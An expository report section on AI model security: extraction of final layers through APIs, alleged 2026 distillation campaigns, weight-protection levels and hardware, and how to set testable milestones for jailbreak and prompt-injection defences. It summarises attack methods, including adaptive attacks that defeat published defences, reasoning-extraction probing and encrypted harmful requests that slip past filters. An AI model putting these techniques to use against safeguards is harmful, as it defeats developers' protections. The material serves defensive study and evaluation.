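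At each step, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of hidden numbers. The length of that list is the model's width. The last layer multiplies the list by a table of weights to give every token in the vocabulary a score, and the model uses those scores to pick the next token. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. One version of Meta's LLaMA has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096.

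A toy model shows why this matters. It has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, and its last layer turns the hidden numbers *a* and *b* into the scores *a*, *b*, *a* + *b*, *a* − *b* and 2*a* + *b*. Three prompts might give:

| Hidden numbers (*a*, *b*) | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
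| (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The attacker can't see *a* and *b*, but can see that the bottom row of scores is the middle row minus the top one. Any further row will also be a combination of those two, because only two hidden numbers can vary. Each row is a point in five-dimensional space, and all the points lie in one two-dimensional plane, so the width is 2.

For a real model, the attacker collects more rows than the likely width and counts how many are independent. Because of rounding errors, no row is an exact combination of the others, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition to measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looked for a sharp drop in those contributions. On an open model with a width of 2,048, the count stopped at 2,048 however many more queries they sent. Their estimate was within one of the true width for five of six open models.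 For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

The attacker can also learn most of the last layer from the rows. In the toy model, the rows determine the plane, but the attacker cannot tell which values of *a* and *b* produced each row. The attacker therefore learns the layer's ten weights only up to an unknown mixing of *a* and *b*, which takes four numbers to describe.

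OpenAI's service returned the probabilities of only the top five tokens, but it let users raise the scores of chosen tokens, and the researchers combined these two features to work out the remaining scores. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the width, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were right.

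Carlini and colleagues recovered only the last layer and saw no obvious way to recover any other. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, the last layer holds about 131 million weights, less than 2 per cent of the total. They saw no immediate practical consequences of losing it, but OpenAI and Google changed their services anyway. The attack is a useful example of two harmless features that leak information when combined. It cost about a tenth as much with both features as with one, so a service could offer either but not both.

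An attacker who only wants a working copy of a model doesn't need its weights. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes copying commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a search engine can compare passages. The researchers collected outputs from OpenAI's and Cohere's models and used them to train copies that started from BERT, an older open model. The copies were accurate and inexpensive to make. An attacker could use such a copy to learn how to write passages that the original would rank too highly. Training a copy on another model's outputs is called distillation, and in 2026 it became a much bigger concern than exact extraction.

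### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Answers that include a language model's reasoning are especially valuable for distillation because they show the steps as well as the result. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gave a larger figure for Alibaba.

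| Disclosed in 2026 | Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | More than 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot AI | Not given | More than 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | More than 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | More than 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they should not be added together. Anthropic reported in September that it had stopped further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February.

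Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. According to the company, the laboratories bought it from proxy services, which open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards and resell access to them. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic switched to that model within 24 hours.

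The campaigns also adapted to defences. One laboratory tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Other laboratories sent Claude conversations between their users and their own models. Some of these conversations contained names, e-mail addresses and company data, so distillation can harm people who have never used the copied model.

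TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly by publication. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in June that Alibaba had not responded either, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. They quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

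In July the Trump administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its main model, and China replied that its AI sector had progressed independently, as reported in The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that some researchers sided with Moonshot, citing a lack of evidence and, in some cases, the model's technical innovations. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported in late September that OpenAI had also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

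On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They advised American developers to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected copiers, and share intelligence with one another.

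Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry called the US claims about distillation groundless and described distillation as a neutral practice that American companies also use. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the claims as a pretext to act against Chinese companies.

The evidence that large campaigns took place is fairly strong, since Anthropic has given detailed accounts of several, and the agencies and OpenAI have made similar accusations. But outsiders cannot inspect the logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The evidence on how much the campaigns helped is much weaker. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, but they inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies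 Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the disclosures do not measure the role of distillation in China's wider AI sector.

Some of the dates in the advisory are also hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1's release, which the agencies date to early 2025. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

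### Why copying is hard to stop

A rate limit, which caps how many requests an account can make, works poorly against a campaign spread over thousands of accounts. Anthropic's June figures come to an average of about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, which is normal for someone who uses a chatbot at work. Some accounts must have been busier or active for less time, but a limit low enough to stop the campaign would probably still affect many ordinary customers.

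A developer can learn little about model theft from a single request. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any business might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Developers therefore have to compare requests from many customers, which raises the privacy problem that Carlini and colleagues noted for extraction. Copiers can also divide their requests among several developers and cloud companies, so that none of them sees the whole campaign.

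Proxy services often save their customers' exchanges without permission, and Anthropic reports that laboratories buy these transcripts. The buyer never contacts the developer, so a developer could catch every direct request and still have its model's answers copied. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route harder to stop than direct querying.

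Developers can also make answers less useful for training. They can hide the model's reasoning, although attackers in the campaigns sometimes recovered it. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend altering answers, but a hospital or software company wrongly flagged as suspicious would then receive worse answers without knowing it. The agencies report that copiers already check answer quality for signs of countermeasures, so they may notice the change. Anthropic wrote in February that it was developing protections that would not affect legitimate customers, but gave no figures for how well they work.

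Watermarks are meant to provide evidence of copying after it has happened. The developer makes a model favour certain words according to a secret pattern, too slightly for a reader to notice. A statistical test can find the pattern in enough text, and a model trained on that text may pick up some of the pattern. However, Wang and Luan list ways a copier can weaken the pattern before training, including replacing words, paraphrasing and translating the text into another language and back. They also cite a proof that one kind of watermark becomes less reliable the more someone edits the text.

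A fingerprint is a distinctive response to an unusual input, which the owner can later look for in a suspect model. (Anthropic's term "behavioral fingerprinting" instead means recognizing suspicious traffic.) A match does not prove theft, because people have posted many chatbot answers on the web. A developer who trained on ordinary web pages could end up with a model that has some of Claude's habits, or even calls itself Claude. Before treating a match as evidence, an investigator would need to know how often models built without theft also match.

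### RAND's security levels for the weights file

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model, including abilities that a distilled copy might lack, and a way round its safeguards. *AI Security Priorities*, a field-wide research agenda from July 2026 (Gekker, Steratore et al.), cites research in which training on relatively few examples removed a model's safeguards and left its abilities intact.

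The usual scale for rating how well model weights are protected comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. The scale has five levels, each corresponding to a stronger attacker than the one below. Gekker and colleagues, several of whom work at RAND, estimated how long AI companies would need to reach the top three levels.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Estimated time to reach it |
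|---|---|---|
| SL-1 | Amateurs | Not estimated |
| SL-2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Not estimated |
| SL-3 | Organised criminal groups and disloyal insiders | About one year |
| SL-4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their routine work | Two to three years |
| SL-5 | The most capable states, with budgets of about a billion dollars | At least five years, with government help |

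The scale suits a research plan because it starts from a threat model. A team that claims SL-3 has to show that it can stop an insider with a password, whereas a claim of "secure weights" doesn't specify which attackers the team can stop.

RAND also listed 38 ways an attacker could get to the weights. Some, such as exploiting software flaws and stealing passwords, are familiar from other break-ins. Others involve bribing or threatening staff, tampering with equipment before delivery, or physically entering a data centre. Closing one route does little if an easier one stays open, so research on a single protection may not raise a company's security level.

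Insiders are a concern. Gekker and colleagues cite a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. They also describe North Korean agents who used stolen identities to get remote computing jobs at American companies. Both examples show how an attacker could become an employee with access to model weights, although neither involved the theft of weights.

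### Confidential computing, weight modules and limits on outgoing data

Encryption protects a weights file on a disk or in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. Anyone who controls that computer could copy them at that point. Confidential computing reduces this risk by running the model in an isolated part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment:

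1. The processor measures the software loaded into the isolated area and signs a report of what it found.
2. A separate server, which holds the decryption key, checks the signature and compares the report with the software that the developer approved. This check is called attestation.
3. If they match, the server sends the key, and the processor decrypts the weights inside the isolated area.
4. The memory stays encrypted to everything outside, including the computer's own operating system and the cloud company's staff.

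Confidential computing is the most mature of the three protections. Major chip makers and cloud companies already sell the hardware. Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working on it for live services, but they still see a large gap between demonstrations and everyday use. Developers lack good figures on how much the protection slows a model, a common way to verify chips from different makers, and tools for monitoring software they cannot look inside. Most work covers models in use, although training involves equally sensitive files.

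Trusted execution environments also run on ordinary processors, which were not designed to withstand attacks by a determined state. Even the best environments depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The proposed alternative is a secure weight module, a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the computation itself. It would have no operating system and would accept only a few commands, such as running the model on a given input. The weights would be stored in memory that the device can write to only once and that has no path to the output. Banks and other organisations already use sealed devices for cryptographic keys, but those do simple calculations, whereas a weight module would need the computing power of a full AI chip.

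The complete module is probably several years from production. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against state attackers would take 18 months to four years to develop. The existing US standard for tamper-resistant devices, FIPS 140-3, was not explicitly designed for such attackers. The module would also have to run large models without slowing them much, and the agenda suggests a target of less than 10 per cent loss in speed.

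Limiting outgoing data can slow the theft of a model's weights because the file is so large. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, occupies 1,000 gigabytes. A thief could send that out in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the developer let only 10 gigabytes a day leave the computers that hold the weights, the theft would take 100 days, giving the developer far more time to notice. That limit would still allow more than a billion words of answers a day. If the thief compressed each weight to half a byte, the theft would still take 50 days.

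Such a limit has to cover every route out, including backups and disks that staff can carry. It cannot stop distillation, because the copied answers leave as ordinary traffic, and neither could a weight module. Gekker and colleagues want researchers to design an interface that limits how much a customer can learn about the model from its answers, for instance by withholding probabilities and reasoning or by adding calibrated noise. Cryptographers spent decades proving that sealed devices can use a key without revealing it. No comparable theory exists for AI models, perhaps because any useful answer reveals something about the model.

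### The October 2026 incidents

Two incidents involving leading AI companies became public in October 2026. In one, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used (TechSpot, *OpenAI employee arrested*, 2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI found no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights.

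In the other, researchers at a security start-up called Cathedral used AI agents to break into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), they reported that the break-in took less than 12 hours and that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said it exposed no weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the rules of its programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

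These incidents resemble two of the routes RAND lists, insiders and suppliers. Neither attack is known to have reached the systems that store model weights, so the incidents are not evidence that anyone has stolen weights, and they provide little evidence about how well the weights are protected.

### Whether public money should protect private models

AI companies own their model weights and profit from them, so a taxpayer might reasonably ask why the public should pay to secure them. The companies already have a strong reason to stop ordinary thieves. Subsidies would also favour the few companies with models valuable enough to interest a foreign state.

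The argument for public money is that a company's losses from a theft may be much smaller than everyone else's. If a hostile state removed a stolen model's safeguards and used the model for cyberattacks, the victims could have no connection to the developer. Gekker and colleagues argue that each extra layer of protection costs more, while much of the benefit goes to society. They also think SL-5 is impossible without help only a government can give, such as counterintelligence and secure sites.

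Three of the agenda's authors would benefit from this advice because they work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and governments. Two of them founded the company and own shares in it. These interests were disclosed, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether they had influenced the recommendations. The agenda is still a better guide to the technical problems than to who should pay for solving them. The experts consulted for it placed both confidential computing and the weight module among the ten most important priorities, but neither among the ten most cost-effective.

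A government can pay for part of the work of protecting models and leave the rest to companies. Gekker and colleagues note that it could set the same minimum security rules for all developers, so that none loses business by spending more on security. Public research money is easiest to justify where anyone can use the results, as with an attestation standard or a published test of tamper resistance. Companies can then pay to install the equipment. Governments are also responsible for guarding their own model weights, including those on military drones that an enemy might capture.

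### What openly released weights change

None of these protections applies to a model whose developer has published the weights, because there is no secret file to steal. Security research on such models mainly concerns integrity, for example whether a downloaded copy matches the one the developer released.

Open weights also affect how much protection closed models warrant. If a public model with similar abilities appears a few months later, a thief gains only a few months' lead, and five years of work on SL-5 is harder to justify. The case for protection is much stronger when the closed model has a dangerous ability that no public model has. Distillation can shorten the time before public models catch up, since a company can train a model on the answers of another developer's model and publish the weights. Anthropic warns that the copied abilities could then spread beyond any government's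 control.

Officials also need to distinguish between learning from an open model and copying a closed one. The NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, but OpenAI released that model's weights for anyone to download. A research call or law that treated all distillation as theft would cover much ordinary work.

Researchers can study copying most easily on open models. A university can distill an open model without breaking a company's terms, and can compare the copy's weights directly with the original's.

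### Research questions

How much ability does a copier gain from a given number of answers? Anthropic has published the number of exchanges, but not how much they improved the copies. A team could distill an open model into smaller ones, varying the number of exchanges and whether the answers include full reasoning, a summary or only the result, and compare each copy with a model trained for the same time on other data. The results could help developers decide whether hiding reasoning is worth the inconvenience to customers, and help officials judge how serious a campaign of 10 million exchanges is. Companies have done some of this work privately, but outsiders cannot check it, and each side in the current dispute has a stake in the answer.

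The argument over Kimi K3 also shows the need for a reliable way to tell whether one model was trained on another's answers. A neutral laboratory could build models for a blind test, along the lines of TrojAI. Some would be distilled from a known model, some distilled from paraphrased answers, and some trained only on web text that happens to contain chatbot conversations. Teams would try to identify the distilled models, and the laboratory would score them mainly on how rarely they wrongly labelled a model as distilled. Even poor results would be useful, because courts and trade officials would then know not to rely on watermarks or fingerprints.

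Can companies detect a copying campaign spread across their services without showing one another their customers' conversations? The American agencies want companies to share intelligence, and no single company can see such a campaign alone. Cryptographic methods let two organisations find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. Researchers could adapt these methods to accounts, payment details and patterns of prompts, and test them on simulated campaigns hidden in ordinary traffic. They should report how many exchanges a copier obtains before detection and how many honest customers the system flags. Public funding makes sense because competitors are unlikely to build such a system together without it.

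The last question is how long a sealed device can protect a model's weights from a skilled laboratory that has the device. A team could start with a small image classifier of the kind a drone might carry, which needs far less computing power than a chatbot. The funder would give a separate team the finished devices, a fixed budget and several months to recover the weights, and record whether it succeeded, what that cost and how much the protection slowed the classifier. The military needs the answer for its own equipment, so the work would be worthwhile even if no AI company bought a weight module. It would also show whether the estimate of 18 months to four years is realistic before anyone pays for a much larger device.

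## Writing milestones that can be tested

A milestone is a result that a programme should reach by a stated date, and it has to specify a test that a weak defence would fail. For example, a sealed device fails if a skilled team recovers the model weights from it within the team's budget. Few goals in national research plans have such a clear condition for failure. Almost any programme could claim to have met a milestone that reads "develop robust AI". The claim might even be sincere, because researchers have repeatedly announced strong defences that other researchers then broke.

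### Why reported defences mislead

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences against adversarial examples that a leading conference had accepted that year. The designers of each defence claimed it could withstand an attacker with white-box access. Seven of the nine relied largely on hiding the gradient from attackers. For example, a defence might clean up each picture with a step that has no usable gradient. The standard attack then fails, so the defence looks robust even though the damaging changes still exist.

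To attack defences that clean a picture before classifying it, Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing, which is nearly true because a cleaned picture closely resembles the original. With this and similar methods, they completely broke six of the seven defences that hid the gradient and partly broke the other. Adversarial training, which does not hide the gradient, held up better, with 47 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

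Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. That year, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 more defences and showed that all of them could be bypassed. The designers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adjusting it to the new one. Most of the 13 would have met a milestone that required only "adaptive testing".

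The same thing happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks used four methods, all of which repeatedly propose an attack, score the result and improve on the best attempts. One follows gradients, one trains an attacking model by rewarding it for success, one has a language model rewrite earlier attempts, and one is a contest among more than 500 people.

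Attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of their designers had reported rates near zero. The table gives the results for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a template from the AgentDojo benchmark, and the adaptive attack is the one that rewrites earlier attempts.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
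|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON (runs the agent again without the request and compares its actions) | 0% | 89% | 58% |
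| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% |

Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs, which their attack could not have beaten in most of the chosen scenarios. They also gave themselves plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken rather than how hard it was to break, whereas a government usually needs to know both.

### What a number of attempts can prove

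Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt had a probability *p* of success, the chance of this result would be:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If the true success rate of an attack is *p* = 1 per cent, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is about 5 per cent. If all 300 do fail, the testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. When every attempt fails, dividing three by the number of attempts gives the approximate limit, so a claim of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 failures in a row. A single success in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent, so a milestone should state in advance how many successes it allows.

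The calculation applies only to attackers like those who took part in the test. Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts at prompt injection failed. The shortcut gives an upper limit of 0.05 per cent on the success rate, but he warned that a more sophisticated approach might still succeed.

In tests that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack on an agent worked 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model and tried them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack worked 81 per cent of the time. More attempts with the old attacks would only have made the 11 per cent estimate more precise.

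Attempts also have to be independent. Three hundred slight variations on one attack provide little more evidence than a single attempt.

Low success rates also add up over repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real results can differ greatly from this calculation, which assumes that attempts are independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for one, ten and 100 attempts, and the table compares them with the rates calculated from the single-attempt result.

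| Attempts | Measured success | Predicted from one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The likely reason is that some scenarios are easy to break and others very hard, so repeated attempts at a hard one keep failing. In CAISI's tests, 25 attempts at each of five harmful tasks raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent, again less than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts. Testers should therefore measure success at the number of attempts they care about rather than calculate it from the success rate of a single attempt.

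### Conditions that change the result

The number of queries an attacker is allowed can double the measured success rate. The adaptive attack against PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 71 per cent of scenarios within 800 queries. Half of those successes took 46 queries or fewer, so a test limited to 46 queries would have measured a success rate of about 36 per cent.

An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows about the defence. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON on a Llama model and succeeded 76 per cent of the time without knowing how the defence worked and 95 per cent once they did. A milestone should normally assume that attackers know the design, since it may leak or appear in a published paper.

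An attack's success rate can depend more on the setting than on the model. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on the first attempt when the agent operated a graphical interface. A milestone should therefore specify the setting, because a developer who could choose it could meate almost any target. It should also state which safeguards are switched on. According to VentureBeat, safeguards cut the success rate of single attempts in coding from 7.03 to 2.09 per cent for a later model, Opus 4.8.

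A milestone also needs to limit how much a defence can reduce an agent's usefulness. PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate in the table, but the agent completed only 39 per cent of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74 per cent without a defence.

Testers also need to attack the undefended system. In one of Nasr and colleagues' contest scenarios, nobody broke GPT-5 whether or not it had the Protect AI filter, so the result provided no evidence that the filter worked.

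Finally, an average can hide the most serious failures. CAISI's 57 per cent average combined sending a harmless e-mail to a stranger with downloading and running a malicious program. Running the program did far more damage and had a high success rate. A milestone should set a separate limit for each harmful action that matters.

### What NIST's proof does and does not rule out

Some plans promise complete protection, which a proof by Vassilev seems to rule out. NIST announced the proof in June 2026, a month after the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published it. NIST presented it as a limit on all guardrails, the rules and filters that keep an AI system within its developer's policy, but the theorem is narrower than that.

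Vassilev considers a policy that forbids certain prompts and a checker *C*, a program that confirms a statement *T* if it receives a valid proof *p*. He proves that for every checker there is a true statement about a forbidden prompt that the checker cannot confirm:

*C*(*T*, *p*) ≠ 1 for every *p*

The main version assumes unlimited computing power, prompts of any length and infinitely many forbidden prompts. A second version covers real models, which can read only a limited amount of text at once. This version assumes that the system has every algorithm that could output a prompt within that limit.

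The proof adapts a 1974 argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. The statement *T* is "every algorithm that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n*".

1. There are only finitely many algorithms of length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, *T* must be true of some of them.
2. Imagine a program that searches all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker confirms *T* for some prompt, and then outputs that prompt.
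3. The program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down. For a large enough *n*, the whole program is shorter than *n*.
4. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than *n* would have output the prompt, which contradicts *T*. The checker can therefore never confirm *T*, even for prompts of which it is true.

The checker cannot confirm a statement about the length of algorithms, but a filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest algorithm that would produce it. The theorem applies even to a filter that rejects every prompt, which is useless but lets no attack through. The theorem therefore does not by itself prove that some prompt will get past any given set of guardrails. Vassilev's examples of ambiguous language and the attacks by Nasr and colleagues make this likely for any chatbot that does useful work,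 but do not prove it.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that, above a certain level of complexity, no fixed verifier can show both that a system's behaviour complies with a policy and that the behaviour is that complex. The complexity claim alone is enough to make the combined statement unprovable, so a verifier could still check a simple policy, such as a speed limit for a self-driving car, in every case. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each decision, which the theorem allows.

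Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, come closer to the practical problem because they require a filter to accept innocent prompts. They use time-lock puzzles, a form of encryption that takes a set amount of computation to open. An attacker hides a harmful request inside a puzzle that the language model has time to open but a much faster filter does not. If such puzzles are secure, there are models that no fast external filter can protect. However, Ball and colleagues built these models for the proof, and the result does not cover a filter as powerful as the model. Such limits are common. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, found that some theorems rule out a 100 per cent guarantee of security, but others are too specific or rest on unstated assumptions.

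These theorems are compatible with certified robustness, which covers only changes up to a stated size. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the "Shadow Attack", which got past certified classifiers with changes that were hard to notice but larger than the guarantee covered. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines provable guarantees with practical robustness at large scale.

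A roadmap should therefore promise complete protection only for properties that a system's design can enforce, such as preventing an uploaded document from changing which tools an agent uses. "No prompt can jailbreak a government chatbot" would be a bad milestone even without Vassilev's theorem, because no number of failed attacks can show that the success rate is zero.

For other properties, the target can be a rate, a cost or a time, such as the number of working days a skilled team needs for its first successful attack or the number of hours the operator then takes to block the method. NIST's stated aim is to make an attack cost more than attackers can afford. It recommends that operators make continual updates and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly.

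### Choosing a way to test

| Method | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | Comparing versions cheaply | Developers can prepare for known attacks |
| Hidden-test challenge | Checking performance on unfamiliar cases | The hidden attacks do not adapt to the defence |
| Paid competition | Finding new attacks | Participants spread their effort unevenly |
| Standing red team | Repeated tests with confidential access | A small team may miss the same things each time |
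| Evaluation framework | Repeating tests in the same way | Results depend on the attacks and the judge it uses |

A fixed benchmark is a good first screen, because a defence that fails against known attacks needs no further testing. Passing it is weak evidence of security. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 Mini with no added defence resisted every fixed attack, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 75 per cent of scenarios.

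Hidden tests, such as those in TrojAI, are harder for developers to prepare for. After their competition, Dziemian and colleagues published the test software but withheld most of the successful attacks, and offered to run the full set for other researchers. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A hidden set built from attacks on weak models would therefore make a robust model look more secure than it is.

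Competitions are fairly cheap. The prizes in Dziemian and colleagues' contest totalled $40,000, or about 15 cents per attempt, excluding staff and computing costs. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts until the end, so participants had not run out of attacks. The organisers plan to repeat the contest every quarter, with new scenarios and models.

People may also find attacks that automated searches miss. Nasr and colleagues tested 29 scenarios with both human attackers and an automated search. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. The comparison favours people because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75 per cent.

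Success rates from competitions need careful interpretation because they depend on the rules. Nasr and colleagues offered $200 for the shortest successful attack in each scenario, so participants had a reason to keep submitting after succeeding. The share of scenarios that at least one participant broke is a better measure for a milestone than the share of submissions that worked.

A standing red team can see confidential designs and retest a system after each update. CAISI and the AI Security Institute could both fill this role. For an important milestone, a funder could first have a red team prepare the test, and then bring in outsiders to look for attacks the team missed.

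Frameworks make tests easier to repeat. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) presents open-source software that runs attacks, evaluates the responses and writes a report. Its example test has 25 jailbreak cases, in which a second language model adapts the conversation to the target's answers. All nine models tested were vulnerable to some degree. But even if a model resisted all 25 attacks, its true failure rate could be as high as 11 per cent.

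The automated judge in AVISE is 92 per cent accurate. If it misjudged 8 per cent of both successful and failed attacks, a model with a true jailbreak rate of 1 per cent would appear to have a rate of about 9 per cent. Lempinen and colleagues let users repeat each test, which reduces random variation but does not correct the judge's consistent mistakes. Where possible, testers should check what a system did, such as whether it sent an e-mail, instead of asking a model to interpret the system's reply.

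### Rewriting a weak milestone

Suppose a draft roadmap contains this milestone: "By 2030, develop robust AI assistants that resist prompt injection and remain useful." The table shows it rewritten for the benefits chatbot that reads claimants' documents, with illustrative figures.

| Weak wording | Replacement |
|---|---|
| "By 2030" | By 30 June 2030, and again six months later with new attackers and scenarios |
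| "develop" | People who did not build the defences test |
| "robust AI assistants" | a complete benefits chatbot that can read uploaded documents, look up cases and send messages. |
| "that resist" | Attackers get 100 attempts at each of 300 scenarios, drawn at random from a secret pool, and succeed at least once in no more than 8. |
| "prompt injection" | They control one uploaded document and succeed if the chatbot's records show that it sent case details to an outside address. |
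| No mention of access | They know how the defences work and can practise on a copy of the service, but cannot see the weights. |
| No mention of budget | Ten experienced people have 20 working days each and $50,000 for automated attacks. |
| No check on the attackers | The test counts only if they also break the undefended chatbot in at least 240 of the scenarios. |
| "and remain useful" | The chatbot completes at least 95 per cent as many ordinary tasks as it does without the defences. |

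The limit of eight comes from a similar calculation. If these attackers could break 5 per cent of all such scenarios, they would break eight or fewer out of 300 only about 3 per cent of the time. A pass therefore supports a claim that the true rate is below 5 per cent. The test is also fair to a good defence, because a defence with a true rate of 2 per cent would pass about 85 per cent of the time.

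Based on its AgentDojo results, PIGuard would miss the milestone for two reasons. Attackers defeated it in far more than 8 out of every 300 cases, and the agent completed only about 53 per cent as many tasks with the filter as without it.

The 5 per cent limit is a judgement about harm, so the department that runs the chatbot should help to set it. If each successful attack exposed one claimant's address, the department might accept the 5 per cent limit for a trial. If a single successful attack could expose every case file, the department should rely on a design that makes the disclosure impossible, and test whether it does.

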